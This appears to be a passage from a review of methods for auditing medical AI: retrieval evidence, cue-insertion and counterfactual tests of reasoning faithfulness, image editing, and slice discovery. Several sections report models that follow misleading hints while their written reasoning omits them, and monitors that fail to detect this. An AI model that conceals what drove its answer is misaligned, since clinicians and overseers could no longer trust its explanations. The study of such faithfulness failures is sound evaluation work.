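Adding GPT-5 to CARE raised its score from 81.0% to 83.1% on the three benchmarks used in training, and from 56.6% to 60.8% on a fourth that CARE had not trained on. GPT-5 alone scored 68.6% on the first three and 62.2% on the fourth. Du and colleagues argue that GPT-5 doesn't play the decisive role, because the full system scored much higher than GPT-5 alone on the first three. But GPT-5 alone scored higher than the full system on the fourth, so the improvement there could come largely from GPT-5's own ability to answer the questions.

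### Textual and visual evidence in MedTRACE

*MedTRACE* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines both kinds of evidence. It reads a patient's notes, images and signals such as electrocardiograms, and proposes several diagnoses. If it rates the evidence insufficient, it can mark regions of the image, extract findings from the record, or retrieve the five best-matching guidelines, articles or past cases. It can make up to three such requests per patient.

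A component called the verifier judges whether each new item supports a diagnosis, contradicts it, or isn't enough to tell. If S is the total support for a diagnosis and C the total contradiction, the system updates its probability by

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(η(S − C)),

where η controls how strongly the evidence counts. The system then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

In one published example, the system first favoured pneumonia, then raised the probability of heart failure from 0.39 to 0.89 after new evidence that included blood tests, an enlarged heart on the radiograph and a retrieved guideline. If those were the only two diagnoses, η(S − C) values of +1.27 for heart failure and −1.27 for pneumonia would produce this change. The final probability doesn't show how much the guideline contributed, but an auditor could test this by deleting the guideline from the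 system's memory and running the update again.

The system can also count the same evidence twice, because it uses its stored evidence to calculate the probabilities at the start of each round and then again in the update. This could make it too confident, although a later step adjusts the confidence it reports.

Lu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Evidence F1 measures how well the selected evidence matches the evidence marked in the test data:

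| Version | Accuracy | Evidence F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 81.7% | 78.6 |
| Without choosing between tools | 79.4% | 73.1 |
| Without evidence memory | 78.8% | 71.8 |
| Without the verifier | 78.2% | 70.9 |

Another agent with the same language model, tools and documents scored 76.8%, so access to the sources can't explain MedTRACE's advantage. The verifier and memory appear to help. But none of these experiments removes or replaces only the retrieved documents, so they don't show whether the diagnoses depended on the guidelines or past cases. A simpler retrieval system in the same comparison scored 75.7%, slightly below MedGemma 1.5, which scored 76.3%.

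Lu and colleagues also count "unsupported" errors, which are wrong diagnoses whose selected evidence doesn't match the evidence that experts marked. MedTRACE's rate was 8.3%, compared with 11.5% for CARE on the same tasks. If these are shares of all cases, MedTRACE was wrong in 18.3% of cases, and in 10.0% it was wrong even though its evidence matched the experts'. More than half of its errors would therefore look well supported to a doctor who checked only the evidence. The measure also doesn't count correct diagnoses with poor evidence.

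### Sources that don't fit the patient

A passage can support a claim in general but not apply to the patient. Guideline E in the invented answer recommends a long-term drain for fluid caused by cancer, but nobody has diagnosed this man with cancer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* treats whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it suits the user's situation as separate questions. To check whether a source suits the patient, the auditor can list the criteria in the passage, such as age, diagnosis and current medicines, and look for each one in the patient's record. Any criterion the record doesn't mention should count as unknown.

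Guidance can also be out of date. *Auditable medical AI in surgery* (2026), a perspective article by Mastari, the founder of a company in this field, proposes linking each answer to an identifiable section and date of a guideline. The design it illustrates accepts only guidelines less than five years old, though the article doesn't propose this as a general rule. Age alone is a rough test, because a two-year-old guideline may already have been replaced and a seven-year-old one may still be in force. The auditor should check whether the source was the current version on the day of the decision. If it wasn't, rerunning the system with the current version would show whether the decision changes.

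Similar past cases can appear to confirm a model's mistakes. Suppose a model has learned to treat a chest drain as a sign of air around the lung, and the search uses the same model's features to find similar radiographs. The search will then match a patient whose drain has already removed the air with other patients who have drains. If 80% of those patients had air around the lung, about four in five of the retrieved cases will support the wrong answer. These cases are not independent evidence, because the search chose them for the same feature that misled the model.

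The risk is greater when the cases come from the model's training data, as they do in MedTRACE, because the model may have learned the shortcut from those same patients. Lu and colleagues kept test cases and their labels out of the collection, so the system can't look up the answer, but the model could still have learned the shortcut. An auditor could replace the retrieved cases with ones from another hospital, or with cases that match on the drain but differ on whether air is present. If the diagnosis changes to match the labels of the new cases, it depends on them, and the auditor should check whether they resemble the patient's case in medically relevant ways.

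### Withholding claims that the evidence doesn't justify

A model can retrieve accurate facts and still draw a conclusion too early. For example, a guideline might recommend a drug for breast tumours that carry a protein called HER2. Citing that guideline doesn't justify giving the drug to a patient whose HER2 test result isn't back yet.

In *Evidence-Graded Decision Authorization for Safe Clinical AI* (2026), Lin, Lin and Lin studied this problem using 60 breast cancer cases. They compared a language model alone, a language model with retrieval, and a system with an authorization gate. The gated system extracts the available evidence, assesses whether it is sufficient, and then applies rules specific to breast cancer to decide which claims the system may make.

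| Measure | Model alone | With retrieval | With authorization gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified inferences | 48.7% | 47.7% | 8.0% |
| Appropriate refusals | 56.9% | 56.9% | 95.0% |
| Factual correctness | 69.8% | 74.5% | 96.4% |

Retrieval improved factual correctness by 4.7 points but made almost no difference to unjustified inferences. This fits the HER2 example, where the missing information is about the patient, so no guideline can supply it.

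The gate's large benefit needs more testing. The 1,260 outputs came from only 60 cases, all about one disease, and were scored by a language model that experts had calibrated. The gate may also do especially well because its rules and the scoring use much the same idea of a justified claim. A stronger test would use cases and standards from doctors who had no part in writing the rules. It would also count how often the gate withheld a claim that the evidence justified, because a system can avoid unjustified claims by withholding too much.

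Mastari proposes recording the reason for each refusal, such as a question outside the system's scope, insufficient evidence or a conflict between sources. An auditor could then tell whether a refusal came from a poor search or a gap in the evidence. A system can also refuse one claim and still give the rest of the answer. In *Claim-Selective Certification for High-Risk Medical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Kan (2026) scores each claim against the retrieved evidence because the same evidence may support one claim, support another only under certain conditions and contradict a third.

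For the invented answer, such a gate could release the advice about the needle sample and ultrasound, add the missing condition to the advice about the drain, and withhold the wrong complication rate. It would probably also withhold the statement that returning fluid can be a sign of cancer, because the answer gives no source for it. That statement is true, and omitting it could delay a diagnosis, so the system should search again before withholding it.

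## Comparing the model's written reasoning with what its answer depended on

A model's written reasoning is harder for a doctor to check than the recommendations in a guideline it cites, because the reasoning is a claim about how the model reached its answer. Fluent detail is weak evidence that this claim is true, since models also write fluently and in detail about images they were never given.

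If a model's written reasoning is faithful, changing the factors it mentions should change the answer, and any other factor that changes the answer should also appear in the reasoning. An auditor can test both conditions, using cue-insertion tests for the second. These tests add a cue to the input and, if the answer changes, check whether the reasoning mentions the cue.

### Inserting a cue

A cue points to an answer without being medical evidence for it. The test has five steps:

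1. Collect cases that the model answers correctly.
2. Choose a wrong answer for each case and add a cue that points to it, such as a colleague's opinion in the text or a mark on the image.
3. Record whether the model switches to that wrong answer.
4. Record whether its reasoning mentions the cue, even if only to reject it.
5. Repeat the test with a neutral addition to see how many answers change anyway.

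For the man with fluid around his lung, the cue could be a note that a colleague suspects scarring. If adding the note changes the model's answer from "fluid" to "scarring", but its written reasoning cites only a thickened lung lining, the reasoning omits the note that changed the answer.

Each case has one of four outcomes. The counts below are invented, for 100 radiographs tested once with each kind of cue:

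| Outcome | Text cue | Image cue |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the cue and mentioned it | 30 | 2 |
| Followed the cue without mentioning it | 10 | 18 |
| Resisted the cue and mentioned it | 25 | 3 |
| Resisted the cue without mentioning it | 35 | 77 |
| Share of cases where the model followed the cue | 40% | 20% |
| Share of followed cues that it didn't mention | 25% | 90% |

The text cue misled this model twice as often, but the image cue caused more errors that readers couldn't trace to it from the model's reasoning (18 compared with 10). The model mentioned the text cue in 55 cases but resisted it in 25 of them, so the total alone is a poor measure of how often the reasoning revealed the cause of an error. If a neutral note had moved 4 answers to the same wrong options, the text cue would account for only about 36 of the 40 errors attributed to it, and the auditor couldn't identify which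 ones.

### Text cues and image cues

Moll and colleagues ran tests of this kind on six models that answered questions about chest radiographs. According to *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues, 2026), the cues included a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer and a box drawn on the image. Moll and colleagues scored the explanations on clinical fidelity, causal attribution and confidence calibration, and four board-certified radiologists validated the scoring. Text cues changed the explanations more than image cues did.

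Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, found a similar difference with everyday photographs. They asked models which of two objects was closer to the camera and added cues such as a written hint or a thicker box around one object. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason mentioned the cues much more often than other models, which almost never did. But even the reasoning models rarely mentioned subtle image cues, such as box thickness.

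The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when it seems reasonable to rely on it. When classifying birds, every model mentioned, at a significant rate, that it had used the background. None mentioned using a person's gender to predict hair colour, although gender affected their answers. This is worrying for medicine because many shortcuts in radiographs, such as signs of a portable machine, are subtle and hard to justify.

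Models can also fail to mention explicit text cues. Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical exam questions without images, then added a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. The researchers detected mentions with a keyword search, so they may have missed subtle ones.

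### Mentioning a cue and still following it

A model that mentions more cues isn't necessarily better at resisting them. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B about the colours of polygons. They marked each image to suggest a wrong answer, then added a text hint suggesting the same one. The results for 50 scenes were:

| Outcome | Image cue | Image and text cues |
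|---|---|---|
| Followed, mentioned a cue | 4 | 43 |
| Followed, mentioned neither | 40 | 6 |
| Resisted, mentioned a cue | 3 | 0 |
| Resisted, mentioned neither | 3 | 1 |

The model followed the cues in 98% of scenes, up from 88%, even though errors with no mention of a cue fell from 80% to 12% of scenes. Of the 49 errors with both cues, 35 came with explanations that mentioned only the text, so an auditor needs to record each cue separately.

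Asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues didn't reduce its errors. On 40 polygon scenes, errors where the model mentioned no cue fell from 6 to 0, but total errors stayed at 39. On recoloured photographs, the error rate rose from 83.1% to 95.4%.

Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, mentioned a cue in all 48 of its polygon scenes with both cues but followed them in half, so its mentions didn't indicate whether it had followed the cues. These rates may not hold for medical images, particularly because Qwen2.5-VL may have been easy to sway. It had answered only half of the original 100 polygon scenes correctly without cues.

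### Removing an object from the image

An auditor can also remove real evidence and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests eight models this way on everyday photographs, using image-editing software to erase one object from each.

The simpler score counts a failure only if the edit changes the model's preferred answer and the model doesn't mention the object in its explanation before or after the edit. Average scores were between 90% and 95%, but a model whose answers rarely change can score well without mentioning the object. In a sample of 500 photographs, removing the object changed 9.4% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers when it answered before explaining. At that rate, a model would score 90.6% even if it never mentioned the object.

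The second score is the correlation between how much the answer probabilities change and whether the explanations mention the object. It averaged 0.30 and 0.26 on two datasets when models answered first, compared with 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned first. The paper concludes that explanations written after the answer are more faithful than those written before it.

Some of that difference may be noise. After the editing software reproduced the photographs without removing anything, 3.6% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers changed when the model answered first and 8.0% when it reasoned first. Such changes are unrelated to the object and would tend to lower the correlation. All the correlations are low in any case, so whether an explanation mentions an object is a poor guide to how much that object affected the answer.

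### Editing the reasoning itself

To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning, Bhowal and colleagues changed one clinical detail in a model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body. They then checked whether the answer changed to the one implied by the edited text. They used yes-or-no and other closed questions from VQA-RAD and presented the edited reasoning in two ways:

| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
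|---|---|---|
| Edited text presented as outside evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited text placed as the model's own preceding words | 73.5% | 61.6% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its meaning altered at most 3.3% of answers, so the edited details mattered. The models were worst at following edits that swapped left and right. Even when the edited text was presented as their own words, LLaVA-Med followed 17.2% of these edits and MedGemma 47.4%. A doctor who read "left" in the reasoning could therefore have little confidence that the answer depended on it.

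Bhowal and colleagues seem to go too far in concluding that an auditor who reads such reasoning is mostly reading what produced the answer. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words and could just restate the answer, as when it wrote that the heart appeared enlarged. Changing those words comes close to giving the model its next answer.

An answer can also follow from reasoning that has little to do with the image. When the researchers presented the edited text as evidence and replaced the image with a grey one, the share of changed answers rose by 2.4 percentage points for LLaVA-Med and 12.4 for MedGemma. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) reports a similar problem in models that include visual information in their reasoning. Corrupting the visual part barely changed their predictions, while changing the text had a large effect.

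### Detecting reliance on text without knowing the cue

In a hospital, nobody tells the person reading a model's reasoning which cue to look for. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim et al., 2026) tested how much this matters. It used mathematics problems printed entirely inside images, so the only relevant text outside the image was a misleading hint. A second model, the monitor, read the reasoning. In one task, it was told there might be a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, it judged only whether the first model had relied mainly on text or on the image.

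For models trained to reason at length, the monitor did better when it knew about the hint. These models often mentioned the hint but worked it into a coherent argument, which the monitor could mistake for reasoning from the image. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, the monitor did better at the text-or-image task. Their shorter reasoning mentioned the hint less often but contradicted the image more visibly. When GPT-5.4-mini was used as the monitor on a subset of the text-or-image tests, it did about as well as the original, so a more capable monitor may not solve the problem.

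The same study measured how the probability of each answer changed as 18 models wrote their reasoning. Many favoured their final answer before the first step or within the first few steps, and later steps reinforced that answer more often than they revised it. Long reasoning therefore doesn't show that the model considered the alternatives.

An auditor's findings also depend on which text the auditor receives. Some models write private "thinking" text before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined open-weight reasoning models that had followed misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where the thinking text acknowledged the hint's influence, the visible answer didn't. In 11.8% of all cases where a hint influenced the answer, neither text acknowledged it. An audit report should state whether the auditor read the full thinking text, a summary of it, or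 only the answer.

### Physicians' ratings of explanations

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, on 207 image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The model got 81.6% right, compared with 77.8% for physicians who couldn't look things up and 95.2% for those who could.

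The researchers had GPT-4V describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge and then reason towards an answer. Physicians used the journal's official explanation to rate each part as correct, partially correct or incorrect. Among the correct answers, 35.5% had a flaw in at least one part. The image description was flawed in 27.2%, the reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V identified syphilis correctly but didn't recognize that two skin lesions shown from different angles had the same cause.

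Only one physician rated each case in the main analysis. When other physicians re-rated 34 of the cases, agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) was 0.47 for image descriptions and 0.70 for reasoning. Physicians who scored higher on the quiz tended to find more flaws, so lower-scoring physicians may have missed some.

Later studies used newer models and harder cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), GPT-5 diagnosed 30% of cases correctly, compared with 83% for board-certified radiologists. For *Beyond Classification Accuracy* (2025), two neurologists classified 100 wrong answers. They attributed 51% to faulty inference from correctly observed features, 27% to misperception, 13% to invented findings and 9% to missing knowledge. We can't use these figures to judge whether explanations have improved since GPT-4V, because they cover only wrong answers, while the 35.5% for GPT-4V covers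 only correct ones.

Ratings like these measure whether an explanation is accurate and plausible, not whether the model relied on it. A medically sound reason may play no part in the model's decision, as with the language model's explanation for Patient 5 in the Tree-of-Evidence study. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore recommends testing faithfulness in a separate experiment that changes the inputs or the reasoning, rather than scoring it from the output alone.

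### What a mention or an omission can prove

Mentioning a cue doesn't prove the model used it. The model might have given the same answer without the cue, or mentioned it only to reject it. Showing that the cue influenced the answer requires comparing the model's answers with and without it.

Omitting a cue doesn't prove concealment either. Rahimiakbar and colleagues didn't test whether their models could identify the marks on the images, so some models may have been unable to report them. A cue can also affect an answer without the model representing that influence in words. If the thinking text acknowledges a hint, that is better evidence that the model could have reported it, but a short final answer may still omit the hint for brevity.

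If the auditor removes a stated reason and the answer stays the same, the result is ambiguous too. Afolabi and colleagues removed the content of one reasoning step at a time from the question, and only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. They take this as a sign that explanations were often unfaithful, but the remaining facts may have been enough to support the same answer. Such redundancy could also help explain why *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers from clinical language models often had less causally faithful reasoning than wrong ones.

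### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Even unfaithful reasoning can reveal mistakes that the final answer doesn't show. About 60 of GPT-4V's 169 correct answers came with flawed reasoning, which checking only the answers would have missed. A doctor who reads that a scan shows a mass on the left when it is on the right has a reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the answer depended on that statement.

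The reasoning can also contradict the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found models that reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave the other. This happened more often when a cue pointed to the wrong answer, and the reasoning sometimes didn't mention the cue. An auditor can search for these reversals without knowing what the cue was, but they were less common with image cues.

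Automated checks of a model's reasoning need caution, because a persuasive explanation can mislead the model doing the checking. *Med-StepBench* (2026) tested whether models could spot false statements about medical images. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 88% of them when it saw only the statement and the image, but 70% when it also received a rationale written by a clinician. In both cases, about half of the statements it flagged were true. It is safer to check each visual claim against the image before reading the argument built on it.

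## Finding the image features and patient groups behind repeated errors

A hospital that finds one wrong answer needs to know whether the model will repeat the mistake, and in which patients. Testing a single case can't show this, and the model's written reasoning often leaves out the cause of the error. The auditor has to compare many cases to find image features that change the model's output and groups of patients with unusually many errors.

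### Altering an image until the output changes

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audits five classifiers that judge from a picture whether a skin lesion is a melanoma. Two of them, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, are phone apps. DeepDerm reproduces a well-known academic model, and ModelDerm 2018 is an early version of a classifier that later gained European approval. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, is a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition. All five take only images, but more recent audits of vision-language models also edit an image and record how the output changes.

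For each classifier, the researchers trained generative models to alter images. Let f(x) be the classifier's output for image x, from 0 for benign to 1 for malignant. The generator G takes an image and a target level c between 0 and 9. Its training rewards three things:

- The altered image looks real to a second network, which tries to tell real images from altered ones.
- The classifier's output reaches the target, so that f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05. For c = 9, the target is 0.95.
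- The generator can turn the altered image back into roughly the original, which keeps the two similar.

The researchers made a benign and a malignant version of each image and compared them with each other. Any change that the generator makes to every image should then appear in both versions and cancel out.

Two dermatologists discarded images with visible flaws. For each classifier, they then examined pairs made from 100 magnified images and 92 ordinary photographs, for a total of 960 pairs. The researchers shuffled the pairs and hid which version the classifier had rated malignant. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the image that looked more like melanoma and wrote down what differed. After the first 100 pairs, the researchers grouped these notes into a list of features to choose from, but the dermatologists could still add new ones.

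This procedure needs white-box access because it uses the classifier's gradients to train the generator. DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two apps' models from their installation files. The developers of some other classifiers declined to share their models.

### What the skin classifiers relied on

Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually shifted the output towards malignant, as a dermatologist would expect. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours or a blue-white veil over the lesion, all of which dermatologists use.

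Features outside the lesion also influenced the output. In magnified images, hair usually made the output more benign. More visible grooves in the surrounding skin made Scanoma's and ModelDerm's outputs more benign. A pinker background made DeepDerm's output more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The pink tint often covered the whole image, so it probably reflects lighting or camera settings.

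In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin was associated with malignant outputs. The effect was strongest for SIIM-ISIC, whose training images showed only light skin. This could mean more false alarms for people with dark skin, but the generator may conflate skin tone with lighting, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The edited images also helped explain particular errors. ModelDerm classified one melanoma as benign, and the edited version it classified as malignant had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair on the surrounding skin. Dermatologists associate darker pigment with melanoma, so ModelDerm had apparently used pigment in the wrong direction. It did the same on magnified images generally, which were absent from its training data.

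The number of pairs in which a feature changed is only a rough guide to the feature's importance, because a dermatologist can miss a subtle change that has a large effect on a classifier.

### Checking the features that dermatologists named

To check the colour result, DeGrave and colleagues used ordinary software to shift the colours of 20,260 images and reran the classifiers. Pinker images again lowered DeepDerm's output, by up to 0.17, and raised Scanoma's, which confirms that colour itself affects the outputs. They could not reliably change most of the other features separately, so the evidence for those is weaker.

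DeGrave and colleagues also tested whether the generator would change a feature the classifier didn't use. They trained a classifier on images without red dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. An older version of the technique altered the dot, which could have misled an auditor into thinking the classifier relied on it. In that version, the second network compared altered images with real images that had similar classifier outputs, so the generator learned to copy whatever those real images had in common. DeGrave and colleagues dropped the requirement that the outputs be similar, and their generator didn't change the dot.

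### Edited images for vision-language models

An auditor can test a vision-language model by erasing a finding from an image and asking the model whether the finding is still there. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* applies this test to colonoscopy images, chest radiographs, breast ultrasound and scans. Software removes the marked lesion and fills the gap to match its surroundings. A control edit uses the same tool and shape elsewhere in the image, leaving the lesion intact.

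The main measure is the share of erased images on which the model denies the finding or refers the case to a person, minus the same share for the control images. This subtracts the effect of the control edit, as the grounding premium does in the occlusion test.

Nine leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, still reported the finding on 41.1% to 61.6% of the erased images. Their differences ranged from 26.9 to 47.0 points. MedScope-4B, a small model trained on this kind of edit for the study, reported 9.6% of the erased findings and had a difference of 75.8 points.

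The software may not have removed every sign of disease, so some of the findings that the leading models reported in erased images may be correct. Two trainee physicians, who didn't know which images had been edited, reported a finding in 54.7% of their readings of erased images, which is within the range for the nine models. Their readings gave the most support for the erasures having worked in colonoscopy, where the leading models still reported 45% of the erased polyps and MedScope-4B reported 1%. The colonoscopy result is therefore the best evidence that the leading models report findings that aren't visible in the image.

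Control edits are also useful in training, because without them a model can learn that signs of editing mean the lesion is absent. Adding them reduced false denials on images edited with an unfamiliar tool from 43% to between 16% and 23%.

An auditor can also use the model's own output to choose what to edit. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) removes the features that a model cited for its answer, then asks the question again. It scores both the answer and the explanation, because a model can give the correct new answer and still cite a removed feature. *Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly tests each phrase in a medical response by disrupting the image region that seems to match it and running the model again, without needing a reference report. However, the software that finds the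 region can choose the wrong one, in which case an unchanged phrase is weak evidence of whether the phrase came from the image.

### Edits that change several features

Erasing a marked lesion is easier than adding a disease or making one worse. *MedEBench* (2025) reports that an image editor able to add a missing key to an everyday picture struggled to add a missing tooth to a medical one. Even a convincing edit can be unsuitable for an audit if it changes more than the auditor intended.

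Zhou (2026), in *Beyond Target Scores*, studied editors that add fluid around the lung to a chest radiograph in steps. A separate classifier scores 14 other findings, such as an enlarged heart or a medical device, before and after each step. If v₀ is the original score for one of these findings and v_t is its score after step t, its drift over T steps is

drift = (1/T) Σ |v_t − v₀|.

Suppose an auditor edits the fluid in an image in three steps, and the score for an enlarged heart rises from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.40 and then 0.50. The drift is the average change from the starting score, (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20. If a vision-language model changes its answer during these edits, the auditor can't tell whether the fluid or the heart caused the change.

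In Zhou, the findings most closely associated with fluid in real patients also tended to drift most. Auditors need to change one finding at a time, even though an edit that also enlarges the heart might be medically realistic. Zhou's editor therefore penalizes changes in the other findings, which reduced the measured drift. The exact figures are unreliable because some published averages exceed 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. The scoring classifier also learned from hospital data, so it may itself confuse findings that often occur together.

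Another approach is to limit where the editor can change the image. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) describes a chest X-ray editor that works only within a chosen region, because earlier editors had also altered signs of the patient's demographic group. This protects the rest of the image, but two features inside the region can still change together.

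Auditors can also edit the background of an image while leaving the signs of disease unchanged. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026) used Nano Banana, a general-purpose image editor, to add a mild mosaic-like pattern to photographs of the retina. For most of 39 disease categories, this had little effect on the probability that VisionFM, a model for eye images, gave to the correct disease. This suggests that the pattern, at that strength, rarely affects the model much, but the test doesn't cover other features.

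### Grouping errors into slices

An auditor can edit only features that somebody has thought of or a generator has produced. Slice discovery instead starts from the model's errors and looks for what the affected cases share. It aims to find slices, or groups of similar cases, in which the model is wrong unusually often.

Average results can completely hide a group of patients for whom a model repeatedly makes errors. MedScope-4B did well in the erasure test, but on a new set of patients it detected none of 48 cases of air around the lung. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* traced this partly to the first stage of training, which had included only four images with the condition. A later stage had also made the model more cautious about reporting findings. After retraining with patients who had the condition in every stage, the model detected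 53 of 100 new cases, and its results on the main test didn't change.

The auditor tests whether a feature marks a problem group by comparing error rates with and without the feature among cases that have the same correct answer. In an invented example, 400 radiographs all show fluid around the lung. The model misses the fluid in 32 of the 80 taken on portable machines (40%) and in 40 of the 320 taken on fixed machines (12.5%). Because every radiograph shows fluid, the difference can't be due to fluid being more common in one group.

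If the miss rate for portable machines fell to 12.5%, the model would miss 10 cases on those machines instead of 32. That would remove 22 of its 72 total misses, so most would remain.

In this example, the auditor already knew to compare the machines. DOMINO, a slice discovery method from 2022, searches for groups without being given the feature. It uses each case's embedding u, correct label y and prediction ŷ. The weight of a case in cluster j is proportional to

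P(j) × P(u | j) × [P(y | j) × P(ŷ | j)]^γ.

The term P(u | j) favours clusters of similar cases. The part in brackets favours clusters whose cases have the same label and the same prediction, so cases with the same type of mistake tend to end up together. A larger γ gives this part more influence.

### DOMINO with reports and metadata

DOMINO originally used only image embeddings. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) added radiology reports and metadata, such as the angle of the radiograph. This extra information helps the auditor group and describe the errors, but the classifiers under audit still received only images. The method needs only the classifier's predictions, the correct labels and a separate model to compute the embeddings.

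To describe a cluster, the method looks for words that are more typical of the cluster's reports or metadata than of those for correctly classified cases with the same label. It then checks whether each word also matches the cluster's images better than the images of the correct cases.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on chest radiographs from MIMIC-CXR-JPG by training classifiers with known weaknesses:

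- Correlation: in training, medical devices appeared mostly in patients without air around the lung.
- Rare group: only 2% of the training images with an enlarged heart were side views.
- Wrong labels: the researchers reversed 30% of the labels on frontal images that showed a finding.

Each experiment had 100 runs, with 1,000 training images and 300 test images per run. The affected group made up 20% of the test images. Precision@10 is the share of a cluster's ten top-ranked cases that belong to this group. The baseline is the group's share of all the classifier's errors, with no clustering.

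| Information used for clustering | Correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Baseline | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

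Adding metadata to the image improved all three results, but using all three sources didn't reliably help. With wrong labels, using all three was worse than using the image alone, and only three of the seven combinations beat the baseline. Metadata worked best for the rare group because it records the angle of the radiograph, the feature that defined the group, but an auditor can't count on the hospital having recorded the relevant feature.

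The small test sets probably made the wrong-label experiment harder. More than half of its runs that used only metadata produced no valid cluster. When Liu and colleagues increased the affected group from 20% to 30% of the test images, results improved for every combination.

### Clusters that arise by chance

Some clusters will have high error rates even if the errors follow no pattern. Suppose a model is wrong on a random 10% of cases, and the auditor sorts 1,000 cases into 50 clusters of 20 without looking at the errors. About two clusters will have error rates of 25% or more. DOMINO is more likely to produce such clusters because it uses the labels and predictions to form them, and so tends to group mistakes together.

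A high error rate in the cases used to find a cluster is weak evidence of a real problem. The auditor should write down what the cluster seems to have in common, collect new cases that fit the description, and compare their error rate with that of other new cases.

Liu and colleagues' scoring makes the search look easier than it would be in a hospital. In each run, the method could return up to five clusters, and the researchers reported the one with the highest Precision@10. A hospital couldn't choose that cluster because it wouldn't know the affected group in advance. Picking the best of five also raises the score. The best of five random lists of ten cases would average about 0.35, even though the group makes up only 20% of the images. Most of the results are still well above 0.35.

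### Concepts inside a text model

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for patterns in what the network computes. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) did this for models that read hospital discharge notes and predict death within 30 days. They studied only text, so their work doesn't show that the method works on images, alone or combined with text.

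They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a longer list of mostly zeros. In their main setup, the list has 8,192 entries, called latents, and only 64 are active for each token. For example, one latent might activate whenever a note mentions palliative care. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to name each latent based on the ten passages that activated it most strongly.

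Mu and Chen then estimated how much each latent contributed to a prediction. Let z_t be the latent's activity at token t, d the direction in which it moves the model's internal state, and g_t the gradient of the predicted logit at that token. The latent's attribution is

A = Σ z_t (g_t · d), added over all tokens.

This approximates how much the logit would fall if the auditor removed the latent. On 30 notes, the estimates ranked the latents in almost the same order as actually removing them (a rank correlation of 0.976). The estimated sizes of the drops were less accurate, with an average relative error of 0.38.

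A latent for palliative care added an average of 0.18 to the logit in notes where it was active, enough to raise a 10% risk to about 12%. A latent for walking independently lowered the logit by 0.29. Both directions make medical sense. To find the source of repeated errors, an auditor could compare the average attributions in false alarms with those in correct predictions.

Mu and Chen also suppressed the latents that seemed to represent formatting or the placeholders that replace patients' names, and retrained the models. In one setting, this raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting such text from the notes before training gave 0.855, although it did less well in the other three settings. Suppressing latents may therefore help, but deleting the text provides some of the benefit without looking inside the model.

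### Names that fit a group but don't explain its errors

A name can describe a cluster accurately and still point to the wrong cause. In the invented example, the model missed more fluid on radiographs from portable machines. Suppose the auditor also records whether each patient was lying down:

| Radiographs with fluid | Missed, portable machine | Missed, fixed machine |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 32 of 80 (40%) | 40 of 320 (12.5%) |
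| Lying down | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Upright | 2 of 20 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

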